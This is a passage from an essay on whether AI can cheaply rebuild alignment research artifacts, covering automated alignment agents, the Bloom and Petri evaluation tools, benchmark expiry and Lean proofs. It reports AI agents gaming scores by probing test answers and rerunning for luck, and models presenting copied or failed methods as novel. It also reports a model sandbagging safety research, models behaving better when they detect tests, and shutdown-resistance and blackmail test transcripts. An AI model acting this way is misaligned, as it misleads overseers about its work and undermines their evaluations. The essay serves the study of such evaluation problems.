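With larger models, computing power became a much bigger expense than research labour. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten failures at once. Each agent had eight H100 chips, so each group of 12 had about 16,000 chip-hours available. At the same assumed price, those would cost about $48,000, compared with about $8,000 for the agents at $4 an hour, so cheaper AI researchers would not have saved much. The average audit rating, where lower is safer, fell from 6.2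 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one.

### How far to trust the comparison with humans

The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing it tested, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result. Chen and colleagues therefore say that this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Giving a human researcher a week with the same chips and scoring program would be more informative, though it would cost much more than $1,200.

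Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. If all 150 methods really closed 40% of the gap, and the scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top method would appear to close about 53%. The held-out results show that the improvement was not all luck, but the audits suggest that the last part of the search achieved little. On deception, the untrained model had an audit rating of 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got 5.4, and the winner got 5.7. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of two failures, so it is hard to tell whether progress stopped halfway up the leaderboard.

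The check on general abilities was fairly loose as well. It had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. A developer might well reject some of these methods for a commercial model.

Most of the target models were small, with two to seven billion parameters. However, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only those ten failures, so this doesn't show that an agent can replace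 the full training in 60 hours. But it is some evidence that the main results aren't limited to small models.

Automated researchers may take much longer to find training methods for failures that show up only after a model has worked on a project for days. An agent can test a chatbot's answers in minutes, but it would need many long runs to measure how often a model misreports its progress on a week of programming. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment research improve more slowly than capabilities research.

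People also chose the benchmarks, and the results depended heavily on that choice. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, the gains also barely carried over. So the agents could regenerate a useful training method cheaply, but only once people had supplied several good tests. If anything, this makes the team's benchmark more valuable, since each new benchmark can improve every method that agents later develop with it.

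### An earlier study in which people helped more

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar success on a single problem, weak-to-strong supervision. This means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including the chips.

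Human direction helped in this study. The agents improved faster and reached higher final scores when each one started with a different broad research direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but this worked much worse than the broad directions.

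These findings may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents did no better when given detailed proposals. A rough direction can stop several agents from all trying the same thing, but an agent tends to abandon a detailed plan when the first results come in. This is some evidence against writing research proposals that specify everything an AI should do, at least for problems with a clear score. It is weak evidence because the studies used different models and problems, and the specific ideas in the earlier study came from an AI.

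The best method from the earlier study also worked on new datasets for judging mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not code. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not set it up well, but the agents also tended to find tricks that suited particular models and data. Using a method may therefore take a lot of work even if finding it was cheap.

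Somebody also has to check for cheating. Some agents worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks the agents used. Chen and colleagues used tighter rules and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 produced a winning method.

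Automated researchers do regenerate one kind of artifact with almost no extra effort, because they log every failed experiment. Human researchers rarely publish their failed experiments. Later systems can search the logs or train on them. The logs are close to what would have been collected under the 2023 proposal to record alignment researchers at work, except that they show how an AI does research rather than how an experienced person does.

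### Improving on old work is not the same as replacing it

The agents in the August study relied heavily on earlier human research. They began by surveying it and mostly stayed close to what they found. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique from 2023. On power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with a well-known published algorithm. The matching ideas for deception are also less surprising than they seem, because the human and the AI cited some of the same papers.

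Chen and colleagues did test agents without the survey. With no internet access, agents working on sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. The researchers ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these two results did, so the survey may not have helped. The agents without it had probably learned about many of the same papers in training. The study therefore shows that AI can improve on old work, but not that it could regenerate that work from nothing.

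A critic can fairly reply that automated researchers don't need to start from nothing, because the old papers already exist and the team is only deciding whether to write one more. In the 30 runs that started with human ideas, one more idea made no measurable difference. However, those ideas were untested proposals that took at most eight hours. A finished method, with experiments showing that it works, could help a later researcher much more.

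*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether AI can regenerate a finished method. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human technique comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The self-distillation technique also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to work out which parts of the attempt the model should change, without a stronger model as a teacher.

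Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces that figure to 15%, which the model apparently achieved by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both wrote up their methods as though they were new and useful. A person would have had to check all of the work before relying on it.

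Two newer models had probably seen the human technique in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly reimplementing the technique, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but that model fell short too. These results are a problem for the legibility bet as well as for the objection. If AI can't yet get the full benefit of a published method even when given the paper, publishing more methods may help automated researchers less than advocates hope.

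Agents beat 28 experienced researchers in the August study but achieved 15% of a human result in Epoch AI's. The difference is probably due in part to the standard of comparison. In the August study, the agents had to beat the best of a few untested ideas. Epoch AI compared them with a technique selected from everything human researchers had recently tried because it had succeeded. The agents in the August study could also do well by combining known methods, whereas Epoch AI asked for something new. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents without internet access on another task with a clear score and also found no fundamentally new methods, although some models did much better than others.

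Epoch AI tested only one technique, and an artifact doesn't have to be original to be useful. A developer who wants to make a model less deceptive will be satisfied with a good combination of existing techniques. The objection is therefore more convincing for routine improvements to known methods than for methods that depend on a new idea.

### Experiments without a score

Much safety research has no leaderboard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked them to produce research good enough for a top AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the results, giving one agent-written paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

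The agents did all the engineering without human help. They proposed research directions much like the original ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

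These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in the August study. The systems around the model were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a clear score makes a very large difference. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Still, some of the faults, such as ignoring the length limit, have little to do with taste.

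If a team has designed a good experiment on deception, a later AI could probably rewrite its code easily. Working out which experiment would settle the question looks harder, so a clear account of that reasoning may stay useful for longer than the code. Agents' engineering ability is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

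An automated researcher that can redo a piece of safety work may still do it worse than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research.

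## Rebuilding benchmarks and datasets

Automated researchers found good training methods only after people had given them good tests, so the objection holds only if AI can also build the tests. AI can now do much of this work. Current tools can write the deception benchmark's several hundred test situations in a few days. They help much less with defining deception and checking the scores.

### How AI builds a behavioural benchmark

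Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, writes a test for whatever behaviour a researcher describes. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain that the researcher starts with a configuration file called a seed. It contains a description of the behaviour, the choice of AI models and, optionally, a few example conversations. AI agents then go through four stages:

1. An agent reads the seed and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might arise and why it matters.
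2. An agent invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user and the instructions for the target, which is the model under test.
3. An agent plays out each scenario with the target. It writes the user's messages and makes up the output of any tools, and it stops when the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches a length limit.
4. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

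The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

For the deception benchmark, the description would be the team's definition of deception. The tool might use it to generate a scenario in which an agent has failed to finish a hospital's staff schedule and a manager asks whether the schedule is ready. The team would read a sample of conversations, perhaps find that half of them test forgetfulness instead of deception, and tighten the description. Gupta and colleagues call this early checking the most hands-on part of the work.

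They used Bloom to build four benchmarks, which test whether a model encourages a user's delusions, sabotages a long task when instructed to, resists shutdown, or favours itself when acting as a neutral judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour on each of 16 models, 19,200 conversations in all. They conceived, refined and generated the benchmarks in only a few days.

Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models, covers many behaviours in less depth. A researcher writes a paragraph describing a scenario, an auditor model holds the conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript on dozens of scales. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 of these scenarios and results for 14 models, and reported that testing a new hypothesis took only minutes of hands-on effort. An unofficial summary of the technical report, *Petri*,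 says that recreating an existing evaluation took about 15 minutes with the tool, whereas building it from scratch had taken more than an afternoon. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, estimates that running a full audit with more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", the user's cost of running the models.

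This strongly supports the premise that regenerating these artifacts will take little effort. A team that spent most of its year writing test situations by hand would be doing work that AI could already do in 2025.

People still did much of the work, though. In Anthropic's comparison of building an evaluation by hand and with Petri, the researcher forms the hypothesis and designs and revises the scenarios in both cases. Petri builds the simulated environment, runs the target, reads the transcripts and adds up the results. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the company's researchers spend most of their scenario-writing time brainstorming what a model might do wrong.

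The Bloom benchmarks also drew on earlier human work. The seed for the sabotage benchmark included two transcripts from SHADE-Arena, an existing set of sabotage tests, and the seed for the shutdown benchmark included a blackmail transcript from an earlier Anthropic study. In a test of self-preference, giving Bloom one example raised the measured rates, and further similar examples added little. In another experiment, Bloom detected most of the behaviours equally well without examples. If old artifacts help later systems mostly through one or two good examples, the team could publish a definition and a few excellent conversations and have a tool generate the other several hundred.

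### Whether a generated test measures the right thing

In one of two checks on Bloom, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Anthropic's shorter account of Bloom gives 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for an open OpenAI model, so agreement with the human scores depends heavily on the choice of judge.

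Even the 0.86 is uncertain, because it comes from only 40 transcripts. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each, so we learn little about how well the judge recognises deception in particular. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they think partly explains why those two models did best.

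For the other check, they gave a model hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or growing more and more cheerful, and tested whether Bloom could tell it from the same model without the instructions. Bloom could do so for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that somebody has deliberately amplified, but weaker evidence that it would detect a model that deceives rarely and tries to hide it.

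A generated test also partly measures the model that runs it. The model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 held the conversations, compared with about 6 points higher with other testers. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. A low deception score might therefore mean that the target is honest or that the tester isn't good at tempting it.

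Human labels can't show whether the target would behave the same way on a real job, because many models recognise tests and may act better during them. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor, and rewrote the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47%. The changes also hid opportunities for misbehaviour among more mundane material, and some targets apparently never noticed those opportunities. These targets' lower scores for drastic action taken on their own initiative could easily be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

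To measure realism more directly, researchers at Anthropic show a judge model one audit and one real conversation, and ask which is the test. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would mistake the audit for the real conversation half the time. Later researchers had the target model criticise the auditor's messages before they were sent, which tripled the rate of such mistakes for three of the four models tested, though it stayed below 50%. The measurement also requires real conversations for comparison, so the researchers collected 20 coding sessions from people at a research programme. A model could have written 20 sessions in minutes, but they would have been useless as examples of real conversations.

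### Why benchmarks expire

A benchmark can stop being useful long before anyone wants to regenerate it. SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the main tests of AI programming ability, contains 500 real software problems. A model is given a problem's description and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers per problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

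OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct programs because of details that the problem never specified. For example, one test required a function name, "get_annotation", that the description doesn't mention. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

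That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the benchmark had little real progress left to measure.

The other reason is that the answers had leaked into training data, because the problems come from public code that developers also use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID number. A model that has memorized the answer can also pass a faulty test, since the answer includes the unstated details. Above about 84%, then, a higher score might mostly reflect training on the answers.

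Regeneration could fix part of this. A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when developers trained it, and Bloom can write new scenarios for every run. But OpenAI needed several large rounds of human review to find the grading faults, even though engineers had already screened the problems. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is less suitable for tests of objective correctness, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct.

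Epoch AI discussed the wider problem in a podcast episode with Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, who builds new benchmarks. Many benchmarks now saturate within months, meaning the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Adamczewski worked on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rewrite an existing program by reading its documentation and watching how it responds to inputs. Many tasks from early in the project had become too easy before the benchmark was released.

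Neither Burnham nor Adamczewski thought benchmarks were doomed. Burnham's main example was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023 that experts had checked carefully. Burnham estimated that it lasted about two years, even though a new kind of model arrived during that time. Adamczewski expected benchmarks to cost more as AI improves, but also expected people to care more about the answers. Burnham recommended releasing small benchmarks quickly and expanding them only if models do poorly on them.

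Suppose that models will saturate the deception benchmark 18 months from now, whoever builds it. Developers get six months of use if the team takes a year to build it, and 17 months if it takes a month. This favours tools like Bloom over the careful handmade version. But a rushed benchmark may have the same kinds of faults as SWE-bench Verified, and a safety team might not discover them until it had relied on the scores.

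Researchers in 2029 probably won't want the team's 2026 benchmark, because they will need a harder one that fits newer models. The test items would then save them almost nothing, so most of the items' value has to come from use in the interim. This weakens the legibility bet as applied to test items, but it also makes the regeneration objection largely irrelevant. If the benchmark helps a developer catch a deceptive model in 2027, it doesn't matter that somebody could have rebuilt it in 2029.

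Because alignment tests saturate quickly, the researchers who improved Petri's realism expect general improvements to the testing tools to stay useful longer than individual tests. That seems right to the extent that the improvements apply to behaviours nobody has thought to test yet.

How fast AI will take over the rest is uncertain. Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that AI made benchmark building about twice as fast. Burnham found that the bottleneck for Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems was having ideas for problems, and hadn't been impressed with the ideas that models suggested. Burnham guessed that it would be six months to three years, leaning towards the later end, before people could simply tell an AI to build a benchmark in some field. This is consistent with METR's more recent finding, reported by Newsroom America, that its staff considered none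 of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Secrecy, comparison and independence

Even a perfectly valid new test leaves the problem of secrecy unsolved. Agents in the August study could not adapt their training methods to the held-out benchmark because they never saw it. An AI can write hidden questions, but somebody has to keep them away from the people and agents who develop the method. A developer that tests its own models can do this only by restricting its own staff and systems, and outsiders have to trust that it did. Even if the questions stay secret, a model can still learn their general style. Gupta and colleagues worry that models will get better at spotting tests if their training data includes conversations generated by Bloom.

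Comparing models over time is harder when the benchmark has been regenerated. Say a model from 2027 shows deception in 20% of conversations on the team's benchmark, and a model from 2029 does so in 10% on a regenerated one. The newer model might be half as deceptive, or the new scenarios might be less tempting. Anthropic says Petri's scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could plausibly provoke the behaviour. Meridian Labs advises users who change the scoring rules to rerun every model they want to compare.

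That works only if the old model still exists. Saving Bloom's seed is not enough either, because the seed specifies which models write the scenarios and judge the results, and a developer may withdraw those too. Keeping the original questions helps, but it doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the software around its version of that test was significantly upgraded in February 2026, so scores from before and after are not fully comparable even though the problems are the same.

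Some comparisons still hold when the test changes. When Gupta and colleagues varied the number of examples, the length of the conversation and the tester's reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost always the least biased of four Claude models. The order of the other three changed, especially with reasoning effort. Developers can probably still use a regenerated benchmark to identify a model that is clearly the best, but they may not be able to use it to tell whether deception fell by a few points in a year.

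The last problem is that the evaluator may not be independent of the models it tests. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage of the four Bloom benchmarks, and Claude models had the lowest rates of misbehaviour overall. Simple favouritism doesn't explain the scores, because Claude Opus 4.1 also gave itself one of the worst results for resisting shutdown, 85%. Some bias is still possible, since one of the benchmarks found that all the models favour themselves to some degree. Petri 2.0 reduces this risk by averaging scores from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judges.

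Using several judges helps less if they all share a blind spot, or if the models have a reason to hide something. OpenAI found that one of its models quietly did worse work on safety research, so the same could happen when AI writes the tests. According to the announcement of Petri 3.0, Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that others will regard its results as neutral. No amount of cheap AI labour would have given people that reason to see the results as neutral.

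### Synthetic examples and records

The same distinction applies to datasets, where the source of the information matters most. A synthetic example, such as an invented conversation in which a chatbot lies about a refund, contains only what a model can produce from its training and instructions. A later model can produce more of these, and they will probably be better. A record contains information about something that happened, such as how long a programmer took to fix a bug. No later model, however capable, could recover that information without the original record or some other trace of the event.

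An AI could write a thousand plausible incident reports of agents deleting customers' files. Developers might use them for training or to suggest test scenarios, but the reports wouldn't be evidence of how often agents really delete files. A later researcher would need records of real cases to estimate that rate, and convincing fakes would make estimating it harder. Much the same is true of the screen recordings and edit histories that alignment researchers might keep, which are also records of real events.

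Old models are another source of records. Anthropic's researchers sometimes try draft scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether a scenario can provoke the behaviour being studied. People can ask an old model new questions as long as its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Once the weights are deleted, only saved transcripts remain. A team that publishes average deception scores without the transcripts would then leave later researchers very little to study.

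Some records come from experiments that people could repeat, but even with AI, repeating them would cost far more than a Bloom run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five laboratory tasks with or without AI help. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of the tasks.

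Hong and colleagues ran the trial because models were doing well on biology benchmarks, which don't measure whether a model helps a novice do laboratory work. An automated researcher could write the protocol and analyse the data for another trial, but the trial would still need a laboratory, volunteers and time for them to do the work. A trial in 2028 would also answer a different question, because it would test newer models on people who had probably used AI for years. Repeating the original comparison would require the mid-2025 models.

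### When people stop working without AI

METR (2026) documented a human baseline becoming harder to collect. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second study, begun in August 2025, collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

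Some of them refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR concluded that its data no longer reliably measured how much AI speeds people up.

As an example of this bias, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 1 hour on each of eight tasks and 8 hours on each of the other two, or 24 hours out of 100. If the developer kept those two out of the study, the measured saving would be 8 hours out of 80, or 10% instead of 24%. METR's raw estimates were that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

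AI was not the only cause. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Nobody has shown that this baseline is impossible to collect, only that collecting it costs more and is easier to get wrong. But nobody can collect the early 2025 baseline again, because it came from developers who were still used to working without AI agents.

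METR's time horizons depend on similar records, which two recent papers have reanalyzed. One of them, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. AI systems seem to find 30-minute tasks only a little harder than 3-minute ones, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

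ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human task times. METR averages the times of successful attempts and uses an estimate for tasks that no human completed. Allowing for the uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't determine whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

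Saving details such as who attempted which task takes little effort, and a team can't always predict which details will matter. But that doesn't justify recording everything, because most records will never be used and some will go out of date, as old benchmarks do. The records most worth collecting are probably those that people need for comparisons over time and can collect only under conditions that are disappearing.

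### Sorting five artifacts

The following are rough judgements about what it would take to remake five artifacts a few years from now:

| Artifact | What someone would need | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 300 simulated conversations that tempt a model to deceive | A clear definition, perhaps one or two good examples, and a capable AI model | Easy, and the new ones may well be better |
| A hidden coding benchmark with sound grading | New problems, a reliable way to find grading faults, and somebody trusted to keep the problems secret | AI can do much of the work, but checking it may remain expensive |
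| A laboratory trial of AI help for novices | Volunteers, a laboratory, and the models from the original trial | Possible with newer models, but that would answer a different question |
| A withdrawn model's answers to a new deception test | That model's weights | Easy if the developer kept them, otherwise impossible |
| Developers' working times without AI in early 2025 | The original measurements | Impossible if nobody saved them |

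The regeneration objection holds for the simulated conversations, which would have taken up much of the team's year. The team could generate them with Bloom in a few days and use the saved time to have people label several hundred transcripts for deception. It could also keep every transcript from current models and the exact settings that produced it. If the labels came from people who had neither built the test nor used AI to judge it, later researchers could check their own judge models against those labels.

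## Rebuilding arguments and research judgement

Before a developer relies on the team's benchmark, somebody also has to argue that a model that rarely deceives simulated users will probably be honest with real ones. An AI model can write that argument in a minute, and a later model will be able to write it again. Checking whether the argument is right is much harder. The objection holds for arguments only if AI can check them too, or if people can check them quickly enough.

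### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for the objection, because a computer can do most of the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in the programming language Lean and build on Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives that library as the main reason for using Lean.

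AI has already regenerated one expensive piece of this work. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised a complete proof in 11 days. A funder who wanted only the formal proof would probably have done better to wait, though Buzzard wondered in Xena's *FLT* (2026) whether Anthropic had spent more than £1 million.

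Buzzard still had work to do, because the project had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's model had done neither, and it had followed an older proof from 1995. Its argument worked only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but mathematicians had already formalised the smaller cases.

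The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a harder test because there was no known proof to follow. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

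1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

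Only the first ground depended on people's mathematical judgement, which they had exercised before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding the theory of the Riemann zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. This is some of the best evidence for the legibility bet. Strangers could accept a 17-million-line proof within a day because people had already written and vetted a short machine-readable statement.

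The proof itself did not last nearly as well. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the new version proves the same five theorems, with identical statements. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

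A computer cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

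AI can write definitions too, but somebody has to check them. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is useful evidence, because leaving out a group would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof might not expose a definition so loose that it made the theorem too easy.

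Lean could check very little of the team's argument. It could verify that a conclusion about honesty follows from formal assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for a real model or that the formal definition captures what people mean by deception. A sceptical developer would question those last two points.

### Predicting the rest of a paper

Outside mathematics, a good published paper can serve as a rough answer key. In an experiment from July 2026, researchers took four recent AI safety papers and hid everything except each paper's main finding. Seven models tried to predict the hidden experiments, making up to 64 proposals in each of four runs. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the proposals to the hidden experiments, counting a proposal only if it changed the same thing in the same way, whatever result it predicted.

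| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Recovered by all models together | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its intended values before fine-tuning | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Whether models notice that somebody else wrote part of their answer | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| How training text about AI affects a model's alignment | 9 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Harmful behaviour that appears only after certain cues | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

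The first three rows support the objection. Once someone has a striking result, AI can think of most of the follow-up experiments that a careful team would run. More capable models weren't clearly better at this. With 64 proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on average than the newer Claude Fable 5 on all four papers.

For the fourth paper, the original researchers had trained models on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers to questions that mentioned the sea. Five of the seven hidden claims concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave while they train it on bad examples, hoping that it will behave well without that instruction. No model connected the experiment to inoculation prompting. When the experimenters revealed one of these five claims, three models found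 the most obvious next step in about a quarter of runs, but they never found the two deepest claims.

The models' ideas may still have been good. One model proposed giving the trained model to a tester who had not seen the training data, to see whether the tester could find the trigger. A safety team might learn as much from that as from the experiments in the paper. A paper follows one of many sensible paths, and another good researcher might also have missed the link to inoculation prompting. It would help to know how many of the seven claims such a researcher would have guessed.

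Matching a paper's claims doesn't show good judgement either. The models recovered all eight claims from the first paper when each made 16 proposals per run, up to 448 in total, so somebody would still have had to pick out the eight worth running.

One commenter found a mistake in how the experimenters had checked for memorisation. Two of the weaker models had apparently recognised the third paper, so the experimenters left them out of its combined score. But Anthropic had released one of those models about two months before the paper appeared. The commenter doubted that any model had memorised any of the papers. A bigger worry was that the prompts had not elicited the models' best performance, and that four papers with a few runs each were too small a sample.

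The experimenters accepted that they had used the wrong training dates. They had also relied on the models' own reports of recognising a paper, so they now asked each model to name the authors from the title alone. No model could name any of the third paper's authors, so the two weaker models had probably made up their claims to recognise it. Three models named four of the fish paper's five authors, most likely because those four had written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject. The commenter suggested that a better test would be to ask for the paper's contents and compare the answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen it.

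Memorisation would have inflated the models' results, so it can't explain the low score of 2 out of 7. Poor prompting or the strict matching rule could explain it. The results are good evidence that AI can suggest many of the right experiments, but weak evidence about which ones it can't think of.

### Choosing between research proposals

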